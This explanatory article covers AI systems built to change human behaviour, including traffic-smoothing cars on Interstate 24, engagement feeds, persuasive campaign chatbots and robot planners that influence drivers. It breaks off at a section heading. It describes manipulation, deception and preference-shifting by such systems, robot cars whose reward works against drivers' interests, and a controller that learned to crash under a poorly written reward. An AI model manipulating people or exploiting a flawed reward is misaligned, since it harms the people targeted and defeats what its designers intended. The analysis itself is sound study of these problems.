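# Aligning AI systems whose purpose is to change how people behave

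## Systems whose success is a changed human response

Most AI systems produce something, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a parcel delivery, but some are meant to change what people do. A car can pace itself so that the drivers behind it brake less often, a video feed can order its items so that viewers stay longer, and a chatbot can persuade someone to sign a petition. Such a system fails if people carry on as before, even if its software runs well. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers in the field usually judge a system's behaviour by people's wishes and reactions, which is a problem when the system itself changes those wishes and reactions.

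Influence, in the broad sense, is any change that a system's actions cause in what a person does, believes or wants. The operator is the company, agency or person that deploys the system and sets its goal. A target is anyone whose behaviour the operator wants the system to change, whether or not that person uses it. A bystander is a target who does not use the system and has not agreed to deal with it.

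### A car, a feed and a chatbot

Dense motorway traffic tends to break into stop-and-go waves even without an accident or roadworks. In November 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES sent 100 cars with modified cruise control onto Interstate 24 near Nashville to damp these "phantom jams" in live traffic. Lee, Wang and colleagues, who came from several universities and from General Motors, Nissan and Toyota, describe the system in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). The state's transportation department coordinated with the researchers, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The government record of the journal version, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, lists the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy as sponsors.

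Most of the people who had to drive differently were outside those 100 cars. Human drivers tend to speed up to close a gap ahead, then have to brake again. A controlled vehicle is a car that drives among human drivers at a speed set by a traffic-smoothing algorithm. It slows early and leaves the gap open, which gives the drivers behind it a steadier car to follow. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* estimates that one such car could affect the driving of up to 20 others around it.

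Lee and colleagues chose among candidate controllers before the test by simulating them and measuring fuel economy, throughput and network speed. Fuel economy compared the total fuel burned with the total distance travelled by all vehicles on the road, controlled or not. Throughput was the number of vehicles passing fixed points per unit of time, and network speed was total distance divided by total driving time. In a stop-and-go wave, the team wanted the largest fuel saving that didn't reduce throughput or network speed; at a bottleneck, they put throughput first. The project aimed to improve freeway energy efficiency by at least 10%, but *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) cautions that the fuel figures come from energy models, so the measured success is only as accurate as those models.

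For a feed or an app, the operator is a platform company and the targets are its own users. The software usually optimises for clicks, watch time or purchases, but it can optimise for other things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists educational outcomes and emotional well-being, alongside engagement and purchases, among the things developers already optimise for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises. In each case the software chooses what to show a person next and records what they do, and the operator's choice of metric determines whether it steers them towards learning algebra or watching more video.

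Persuasive AI assistants are now used outside the laboratory. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia, adopted the bots even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that the bots also collect data that campaigns use to shape later messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies have begun to deploy AI sales agents or to place sponsored content inside chatbot conversations.

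A persuasive AI system's success can be measured by people's opinions or by their actions, and the two measures can give different results. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions, and a signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the next, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. Participants also reported how far they supported the petition. Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, filling the conversation with information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least. Tuning an assistant on opinion surveys may therefore produce a different assistant from tuning it on signatures. *AI out-persuades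 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a contest between an AI and a professional canvassing firm that used another measure, real donations to charity.

### The vocabulary of choosing

Engineers describe all three systems in the language of decision theory. An agent is whatever selects the actions, conscious or not. The state is everything about the current situation that matters to the task. A policy is the rule for choosing the agent's next action from what it has observed. The reward is a number that scores each step, and training pushes the policy towards the largest expected total reward. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

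Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, supply a small example. A robot car and a human driver share a road. The state holds the position and heading of both cars, and the robot's action is its own steering and acceleration. The next state also depends on the human's steering and acceleration, which the robot cannot set. It therefore needs a response model, a prediction of how the person will react to each thing it might do. For one experiment the researchers gave the robot car this reward at each step:

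r = −v − 10c

Here v is the speed of the human's car, and c is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out where the robot car is going and how fast. It gives a high score when the human slows down without a collision and, taken literally, an even higher score when the human drives in reverse.

This framework treats the person as part of the environment, like the road surface. That simplification is tolerable for modeling how a driver brakes, but worse for modeling what the person wants, because the ordinary model keeps the standard of success fixed while the system acts. The dynamic-reward model drops that assumption and lets the system's actions change a person's preferences.

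### Side effect, means and purpose

An AI system can influence people as a side effect, as a means or as its purpose. People step around a delivery robot on a pavement, but this is a side effect, since its planner treats them as moving obstacles and the robot would do its job equally well on an empty street. A car trying to merge uses influence as a means when it edges towards the next lane to make the driver there yield. For the car with the reward above, or a chatbot scored on signatures, influence is the purpose because the score depends on the human response itself.

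Carroll and colleagues describe a way to draw the first of these lines, using a diagram of what causes what between the agent's actions and its reward. If some path runs through a person's behaviour or state of mind, the agent has an incentive to influence that person. It may not act on that incentive, because it may have too little data or training to find the behaviour that increases its reward. They therefore add a second test, taken from other researchers' work on agency, of whether the system would change its policy if people reacted differently. The delivery robot passes from one kind of influence to another when it meets this second test. The path through people exists from the start, since people who step aside speed up the delivery. A robot that learns from experience and is rewarded for speed could discover that driving straight at pedestrians clears the pavement, without anyone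 changing its goal.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential only if the person behaves differently from before and the robot's expected total reward also rises. This definition excludes side effects, so it suits engineers who want to optimise influence but is less suitable for studying harm, because a person can be badly affected by a change that does not raise the robot's reward.

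Within a single product, one change in the user can be the purpose and another a means to it. A feed rewarded for watch time has the user's watching as its purpose. If viewers with narrower tastes are easier to keep watching, then a preference shift, meaning a change in what people want rather than in what they do, becomes a means to that purpose, though the operator may never have thought about users' tastes.

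Cruise control shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system is meant to change how people behave. Ordinary adaptive cruise control affects the drivers behind, but its makers design it mainly for safety and comfort, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the effect on traffic is a by-product. CIRCLES overrode the same equipment to smooth traffic. In either case, the driver behind sees only a car slowing down. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) distinguishes automated cars that respond only to the vehicles ahead, and so merely influence the traffic behind them, from cars that also use the state of the traffic behind as feedback, which it calls traffic control proper. This distinction is based on what the car measures, so it does not establish what the designers intended. A car that senses only the traffic ahead can still be designed solely to smooth the traffic behind it.

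### Why the usual yardsticks bend

A common way to align a system is to learn from people's responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, builds a reward from people's judgements of the system's answers and trains the system to score well on it. Recommender systems learn from clicks in a similar way. Both methods treat the response as evidence of what the person wanted. This inference is reliable while the system has little influence over the response. Once it has more, a high score may mean either that the system served the person or that it changed the person so that they respond in ways that score highly. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it, though to the operator this looks like interest.

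When a system influences people as a side effect or a means, designers can try to remove the incentive by restricting the system's actions, penalising influence in the reward, or having it plan as though its outputs had no effect on the user. These methods don't work well for a system whose purpose is influence. Software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe about mathematics, and it would be useless if it ignored that incentive. The pupil may even have asked for this influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore resist the proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, because it would condemn tutoring software along with harmful systems.

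Asking people what they want is of limited help. Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, and what they say they want after reflection, such as a more fulfilling life. A system that can widen or narrow that gap partly shapes whichever answer the operator collects. Asking afterwards whether the person approves of the change does not help either if the approval may be part of what changed.

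Another question is whose wishes count. The pupil with the exercises is both user and target. The driver behind a controlled vehicle is a bystander who may save fuel. A voter who gets a text from a campaign's bot starts as a bystander but is also a target, because the campaign, as operator, wants to influence her for its own ends. It is not clear that replying makes her a willing user. The bot could be aligned in the sense of doing what its operator intends and still work against her interests.

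*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that most systems deployed among people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. It also notes that targeted influence is technically easy, because a developer can reward the outcome they want, but that preventing undesired influence is much harder. On that view, systems designed to influence people are clear examples of a general problem, with the advantage that their goal is explicit.

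### Names for ways of moving people

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation among the techniques open to an AI assistant. Behavioural economics adds the nudge. Short definitions of five of these will do for most purposes:

- Persuasion is an open attempt to change what someone thinks or does; rational persuasion does so by reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject.
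- A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing options or changing their cost much, such as a new default on an organ-donor form.
- Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though the exact definition is in dispute.
- Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false, which a speaker can manage with true statements.
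- Coercion is the reduction of a target's acceptable choices to one.

The categories overlap, and some influence fits none of them neatly. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also mention graphic smoking warnings, which give smokers no new information but which not everyone considers manipulative. The terms also developed around talk and choice, so they fit cars poorly. A controlled vehicle gives the driver behind it neither reasons nor false beliefs, and it leaves that driver free to change lanes, so "nudge" is probably the closest term. A merging car that makes another driver choose between yielding and colliding looks more like coercion, even though human drivers do this every day.

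Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system faces four questions. How does the influence work, and does it last once people have learned what the system does? What should the system aim at, given that clicks, signatures and fuel figures are all proxies for something else people care about? Who may authorise the system, given that a driver in traffic has no way to accept or refuse the influence of the car in front? And how can anyone check what the system is doing? Outsiders seldom get access to large platforms' recommender systems, as Carroll and colleagues observe, and a company that let researchers in would risk its reputation if they found manipulation.

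## How an agent plans through people's reactions

A self-driving car does badly in dense traffic if it treats other drivers as moving obstacles. Its planner predicts where each car will go and keeps out of the way, so it may wait a long time for a gap. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) mentions cars that never manage to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers edge forward and rely on someone to brake. A car can do the same if its planner has a response model, which predicts how other drivers will react to what the car does. Much of the research on robots that influence people concerns how to obtain that model, and what to do when people stop reacting as it predicts.

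### Predict, score, choose

The planner predicts how the person would react to each action the robot could take. It uses the robot's reward to score the situation that each action and reaction would produce together, then chooses the action with the highest score. Usually the robot carries out only the first step of the plan, observes what the person does, and plans again.

Here is a toy version with made-up numbers. A car pushes into the next lane with force a. The driver there yields by b·a, where b measures how readily that driver gives way. Pushing also costs the car something in risk and rough handling, and this cost rises faster than the force does. The car's payoff is

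b·a − 0.5a²

which is largest when a equals b. If b is 0.8, the best push is 0.8 and the payoff is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle in effect sets b to zero, so it never pushes and earns nothing. All of the gain comes from the response model, and so does the danger: if the driver's true b is 0.3, a push of 0.8 loses 0.08. The driver's lost time appears nowhere in the formula.

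### The car as leader

In a leader-follower game, which game theorists also call a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other makes the best reply. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the human driver as a planner who responds to the car in this way. Dragan, a co-author, later wrote the method out in two steps:

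- h(p) = the human plan h that maximises R_human(x, p, h)
- best p = the car plan p that maximises R_car(x, p, h(p))

Here x is the current state, p and h are short sequences of steering and acceleration, and each R is the total reward over that period. The function h(p) corresponds to b·a in the toy example. Because one maximisation is nested inside the other, the planner has to solve the human's problem for every plan it considers. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, warns that this may be too slow for real-time driving without approximations. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a set of candidate actions for each car. It finds the follower's best response to each of the leader's actions, then picks the action with the best outcome for the leader. If several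 responses are equally good for the follower, it optimistically assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader.

Sadigh and her co-authors estimated the human's reward with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes that reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the distance to lane boundaries and to other cars. People drive in a simulator, and the algorithm fits the weights to what they do.

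In a fuller game, the driver would also try to influence the car. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving that game: the computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria and nobody knows which one a given driver has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. The simpler model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and chooses the best response to it.

Even so, the car made manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. In a simulator study, the car earned a significantly higher reward when it planned for people's reactions than when it treated people as obstacles. It also adapted its plan to the driver. In an example from Sadigh, the car gives up a merge when it detects that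 the other driver is distracted.

The method assumes that everyone agrees on who leads. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) points out that two cars that can't communicate can't agree on this. If both plan as leader, one changes lane while the other keeps going, and they crash. The 2026 hardware controller avoids the problem by taking the roles as an input, which isn't possible for strangers on a road.

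Drivers may also react in ways that a simple model of self-interest would not predict. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, 19 people in a simulator turned left across the path of an oncoming automated car. The car's brief decelerations affected their decisions, but its brief accelerations did not.

### Probing people to improve the model

A planner can also influence a person to learn what they are like. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inched forward at an intersection to test whether the other driver would let it through. The reaction gave evidence about that driver's style or attention, and probing this way worked significantly better than passive watching.

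*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) applies the idea to cooking. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so watching someone mix batter tells a robot little about which one they are making. For each possible state, the method calculates how strongly the person's next action depends on their goal. The robot then steers the person towards states where the action depends strongly on the goal, while still doing its share of the work. It identified goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The method also worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person has a reason to hide their strategy. It needs a list of possible goals in advance and assumes that the person sticks to one of them.

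### Learning a hidden strategy

The leader-follower method requires an estimate of the human's reward. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't. It assumes that a person's steering and braking come from a strategy, such as following a car or getting round it, which a few numbers can represent. The strategy, which the robot never sees directly, stays fixed during one encounter but may change before the next, depending on what the robot did.

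Two neural networks learn to represent the other party's strategy. An encoder predicts the other party's next strategy from the record of the last encounter. A decoder uses that prediction to forecast the robot's observations and rewards in the next encounter. Training improves both networks by comparing the forecast with what happened, so nobody has to label strategies by hand. The robot's policy then takes the predicted strategy as an input.

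An agent can learn to influence people when it is trained to maximise its total reward over many encounters instead of its reward in each one. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car meant to slow a commuter near roadworks. If the car stops suddenly today, the commuter slows down, but tomorrow they will probably go around it. A car trained on the total reward should first get the commuter used to following it and then slow down gradually.

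The researchers tested the method on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where its last shot was blocked. A standard learning algorithm with no model of strategy blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, and the new method blocked 91%. The researchers also added a reward for blocks on the left. A version that maximised reward one encounter at a time left the striker's shots evenly spread, while the full version led the striker to aim 41% of them to the left. The striker changed its aim after every shot, so at most half of its shots could have gone left.

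None of these results show the agent influencing a person. The full version was too brittle for human opponents because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imperfectly. Only the version without influence was tested against a person. Playing one expert, it stopped 29 of 40 shots, while the standard algorithm stopped 18.

### Learning influence from recordings

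Trial and error on people can be unsafe, and a realistic simulator of their mistakes is hard to build. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead used recordings of people playing with each other. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without new trials. The main risk is that the algorithm overrates actions that the recordings don't contain, so the paper used a version that lowers the estimated value of those actions.

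The researchers used a simplified form of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They recorded 20 games under the ordinary rules and five in which one player had an extra task that the partner didn't know about. They then changed the scoring so that a soup earned double points if the agent's human partner delivered it. No recording showed a player passing a plate to get the partner to serve. But players sometimes put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and sometimes picked up a plate that happened to be close. The algorithm combined these behaviors. Its agent left a plate next to the human and went to get ingredients, and the human dropped an onion and plated the soup.

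Ten people played with the agents, completing 30 games per method in each kitchen. The trained agent scored higher than both the agents that imitated the recordings and one trained by self-play in a simulator.

In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's strategy and updated that estimate during the game. Tomato soup was now worth double. If the partner headed for the onions, the agent stood in the way until the partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. To check whether the higher scores came from a change in the partner, Hong and colleagues paired all the agents with a scripted player that always took onions. The agents then performed about equally, which is good evidence that the higher scores had come from people changing their behavior. Teams also earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of such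 a change because no soup is ready at the start of a game. Each game lasted only 400 steps, too short to show whether someone would still pick up the plate in their tenth game.

### Why influence fades

Suppose the driver in the toy example learns from each encounter that the car will back off if nobody yields, and b falls by a tenth each time.

| Encounters so far | b | Payoff of the original push (0.8) | Payoff if the car re-plans (a = b) |
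|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

After ten encounters, the push that used to earn 0.32 loses about 0.10. Re-estimating b each time prevents the loss, but the payoff still shrinks towards zero.

A planner can do better if it accounts for the decline its own pushing causes. Say there are two encounters, and b in the second is 0.8 minus half the force of the first push. A car that plans one encounter at a time pushes with force 0.8 and then 0.4, and earns 0.40 in total. A car that plans both together pushes with about 0.53 each time and earns 0.43. Here planning ahead makes the car gentler at first, but it could make the car more aggressive if drivers learned by a different rule.

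Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, watched people learn about a virtual self-driving car in an online game. Each participant and the car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends 20 times. Whichever was nearer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took, so they earned more by going first. For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and reversed off the bridge if they drove at it. Sixteen of them discovered this and forced it back at least once, and all of those did it again.

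The other 37 participants faced a car that retaliated. After a round in which a participant forced it back, the car drove slowly across the bridge, sounding its horn, until that person could earn no more than two cents. Of the 31 who tried forcing it back, 14 did so only once. The car used the horn and the delay together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, although participants mostly cited the lost money in their comments.

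This experiment shows that people learn to exploit a car whose reactions they can predict. Sagheb and colleagues cite it as evidence for the broader claim that robots quickly lose their influence over people, but it didn't track a car that began with influence and then lost it.

Sagheb and colleagues ran that test. Their car used the leader-follower method and the reward described in the previous section, which goes up as the human slows down. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. By the end, they passed significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded even at the start. Ten more people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and in all three settings they got significantly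 further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better handling of the simulator probably doesn't explain the change. Throughout, the car's planner predicted each driver's reaction as if the driver had never met the car before.

### Planning for people who adapt

The remedy adds two hidden quantities to the physical state. The first, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive. The second, φ, is the rule by which the driver changes strategy, which also shifts with experience. A driver may begin with the rule "slow down when the robot cuts in" and end with "speed up when the robot cuts in". The result is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process because the robot can measure positions and speeds but has to infer z and φ. The robot assigns probabilities to the possible values of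 z and φ, updates them after every human action, and chooses its own actions partly for their effect on later encounters.

The older methods are simplifications of this one. Leader-follower planning leaves out φ and assumes the driver already knows the car's plan. Xie and colleagues' method keeps z but treats the rule for changing strategy as constant and its best guess about the person as certain.

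An exact solution is rarely practical, so Sagheb and colleagues used an approximate solver. Over 100 encounters with each simulated driver, their car slowed the driver more than a leader-follower car did and had fewer collisions. But the simulated drivers switched between leading and following, the two possibilities the car's model allowed for, and real people may not fit either.

For cases where even the approximate solver is too slow, the researchers devised a shortcut that adds a bonus to the robot's reward for keeping the person uncertain about what the robot is optimising. They tried this on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks for a tower, and crossed the drone's path 25 times with each of two controllers. The leader-follower drone always gave way at the same distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and late, and it spent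 significantly less time backing up. The study is weaker evidence that influence fades. The leader-follower drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), the preliminary paper on this work, concluded that less predictable robots "may be more influential in the long-term".

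In a driving simulator, 20 participants drove alongside three versions of the car, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. One version used leader-follower planning, another added random noise to the same plan, and the third used the full model. All three slowed people down at first. Over the 30 encounters, participants found ways round the first two, so random noise alone isn't enough to keep the car's influence. At the end, the full-model car was still slowing them on the highway and crossing the intersection ahead of them. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Participants rated it the hardest to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it.

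*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Sagheb co-wrote, found that the unpredictability of the earlier approach narrows safety margins and reduces people's trust and comfort. The paper's planner tracks how far a driver sees the car as assertive or as a pushover. It penalises both looking like a pushover and behaving erratically, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines the relative weight of the two penalties. In a user study, this car performed about as well as the unpredictable ones, and participants trusted it significantly more. On real vehicles, the planner completed ten merges in a row, with the human driver yielding consistently.

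All of these experiments involve one robot and one person. Each additional person adds another z and φ to infer, and Sagheb and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which simplifications would make a group manageable. This problem applies to a car that smooths traffic waves, because it has a whole line of drivers behind it.

### A gain for the robot, none required for the person

Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence requires the robot to gain but does not require the person to. In their driving studies, participants scored points for making progress along the road, and the car earned reward for holding them back. "Maintained influence" therefore means the car kept people from doing what they were trying to do, although fewer crashes at the intersection may have made up for some of the lost points. The researchers describe the car's purpose as keeping drivers to a safe speed, but its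 reward contains no speed limit.

This leaves out the driver's loss. Suppose that in the toy example the driver loses 0.5 for each unit of yielding. With the original push of 0.8, the car gains 0.32 and the driver loses 0.32, so the influence only moves value from the driver to the car. If the planner gives the driver's loss the same weight as its own gain, the best push drops to 0.4. The car then gains 0.24 and the driver loses 0.16.

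The same planning can also benefit the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects. People tend to grab an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot was rewarded for the person's comfort over the whole task, so it held the object in a way that made the easy grip comfortable later too. Like the cars, the robot changed what people did, but it left them better off because of the reward its designers chose. Hong and colleagues similarly note that their cooking agent can act as a coach, but that under the wrong objective, pushing people to perform "better" makes them perform worse.

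The car's influence faded in these studies because drivers learned to protect their own progress from a car that worked against it. To an engineer this is a failure of the response model, but it was an improvement for the drivers. A planner that anticipates their learning takes away some of that protection, and adding a term for trust doesn't restore it. The planner built by Mun and colleagues favours behaviour that drivers can understand, but a car can be easy to understand and still delay the driver behind it by the same few seconds at every merge.

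## Traffic-smoothing cars and the drivers around them

A controlled vehicle in heavy traffic influences a whole line of drivers for as long as they stay behind it, while a merging car influences one driver for a few seconds. The controlled vehicle also relies less on what drivers think of it than the cars in the previous section did. Even a driver who expects the car ahead to give way has to match its speed or change lanes.

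### How a jam forms without an obstacle

Suppose a driver in a dense line of cars eases off the accelerator for a moment. The driver behind reacts a little late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to slow down more than the first driver did. Each driver after that slows down even more, until somewhere down the line a car stops. Cars at the front of the stopped group then pull away while others arrive at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road. Engineers call a line of traffic string-unstable when a small disturbance grows like this from one car to the next.

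The fewer controlled vehicles there are, the more of a dip in speed each one has to absorb to keep the wave from growing. Suppose, for illustration, that each human driver makes the dip 10% larger. A dip of 1 m/s then grows to about 10 m/s over 24 cars, so if every 25th car is controlled, it can pass on only about a tenth of the dip that reaches it. If every tenth car is controlled, the dip grows to only about 2.4 m/s in between, and each controlled vehicle can pass on about two-fifths of it.

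A traffic-smoothing car uses the empty road in front of it to absorb drops in the speed of traffic ahead. If the car ahead stands still for ten seconds, a car that keeps rolling at 5 m/s needs 50 metres of free road to avoid stopping too. It gets that space by slowing early or by always keeping a larger gap. The drivers behind then slow to 5 m/s instead of stopping, and save the fuel they would have burned to get moving again.

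### Experiments on a ring

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular road with no bottleneck, and stop-and-go waves still appeared. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that ordinary human driving is enough to produce them. Tadaki and colleagues later varied the number of cars in a ring experiment and found that the waves also depend on traffic density.

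Stern and colleagues (2018) had twenty-one people drive in a circle until stop-and-go waves formed, then switched one car to an automatic controller called FollowerStopper. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that speed variance fell by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%.

FollowerStopper holds a fixed target speed when the gap ahead is more than 6 metres, stops when it is less than 4.5 metres, and blends the two in between. Both distances grow with the square of the closing speed. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the car starts to slow at 15 metres and aims for a standstill at 7.5. Holding the target speed smooths traffic because the car doesn't rush to close the gap each time the driver ahead speeds up.

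Caltrans, California's transport department, describes the result as a saving of "up to 40%", the top of the range. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) credit the same experiment with a 15% cut in carbon dioxide, which they treat as equivalent to a cut in fuel. The difference probably comes from the energy model or from which runs the researchers counted.

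A ring is also an unusually good place to smooth traffic. Ji and colleagues point out that the cars there drove below 30 mph and met about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real motorway. Nobody could overtake or leave. On a ring, the drivers behind the controlled vehicle are also the drivers ahead of it, so once it has calmed them, it meets fewer waves. On an open road, waves keep arriving from traffic it can't influence.

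### The CIRCLES controller

The CIRCLES consortium split the job between a central server and the cars. The server ran the Speed Planner, which set a target speed for each stretch of road using data from INRIX, a traffic-data company, and one report per second from each of the consortium's cars. INRIX averaged its figures across all lanes and over segments of about half a mile, and they arrived about three minutes late. The planner estimated current traffic conditions, then smoothed the speeds along the road so that a car could start slowing before its driver saw brake lights.

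Lee and colleagues describe how, on 97 of the 100 cars, the on-board controller sent electronic button presses to the car's ordinary cruise control. These changed the maximum speed and selected one of three following gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The controller could not measure the distance to the car ahead and received only a signal for whether there was one within about 80 metres. The cruise control kept the safe distance. This was a coarse way to steer traffic, but it allowed the team to use nearly a hundred cars instead of a few.

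The controller was a neural network that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed a speed record from a real drive on Interstate 24. Behind it came one controlled vehicle and 24 simulated human drivers. Their response model was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. With the team's settings, a driver's acceleration is

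1.3 × [1 − (v/35)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the driver's speed in m/s, s is the gap in metres, and s* is the gap the driver prefers:

s* = 2 + 1.24v + v × (closing speed)/3.22

Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 m/s with the preferred gap of 14.4 metres. If the car ahead slows to 8 m/s, the preferred gap rises to 20.6 metres and the driver brakes at about 1.4 m/s², an overreaction that makes the simulated waves grow.

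This simulated driver has neither the hidden strategy z nor the learning rule φ from the previous section, and it will follow the thousandth controlled vehicle exactly as it followed the first. Shen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model of how individual cars behave may not represent traffic as a whole well enough to support conclusions about real roads.

### What the reward left out

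Jang and colleagues went through five versions of the controller, and their results illustrate how hard it is to write an objective for influence. The first version penalised only the controlled vehicle's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation the cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left very large gaps. The second version added a constant bonus at each step and a penalty for leaving the permitted range of gaps. The crashes continued, and most of the controllers made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled vehicle but not for the traffic as a whole.

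In the third version, the researchers counted the fuel of the 24 cars behind as well, and trained over a longer horizon. The crashes stopped. Fuel economy improved by 20% for the whole line and 27% for the controlled vehicle. But the car always kept the largest gap it was allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty on the gap itself. The deployed version used this reward at each step:

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − target speed)² − c₃(average fuel use) − c₄(1 if the gap is out of range)

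Here a and v are the controlled vehicle's acceleration and speed, and each c is a weight. The average covers that vehicle and the simulated drivers behind it. Jang and colleagues note that without some limit on the gap, stopping would use the least energy.

CIRCLES also worked on an optimal-control version of the problem, which replaces fuel with a simpler quantity. It minimises

Σ a²

summed over time and over all the cars, controlled and human-driven, while keeping the gap between a lower and an upper limit. Squaring makes gentle braking cheap. A car that sheds 3 m/s by braking at 0.5 m/s² for six seconds adds 1.5 to the total, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² for one second adds 9. The formula contains no travel time, and a stationary car adds nothing to the total, so the limit on the gap again has to rule out stopping.

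### Savings in simulation

Before the road test, the team simulated the controller it later deployed in three kinds of traffic, with the controller running on 4% of the cars. The changes below are relative to a line of simulated human drivers, and the ranges cover two variants of the Speed Planner. Fuel per mile is calculated from the miles per gallon that Jang and colleagues report.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles passing per unit of time | Average speed |
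|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free-flowing | about 0 | about +2% | under +1% |

The network that did best in traffic waves also cut fuel use by at least a quarter on an open road, but it did so by slowing all the traffic, by 28% with one planner and 34% with the other. This would have been a success if fuel use were the only target, but the team switched to a second network at speeds above 60 mph to fix the slowdown.

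Other simulations gave smaller savings. On one congested recording from Interstate 24, the controller raised miles per gallon by 9.1%. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reported savings of over 15% with a related controller on recordings with many waves, again with 4% of cars controlled. All these figures rest on the assumption that the simulated drivers respond as real ones would.

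### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

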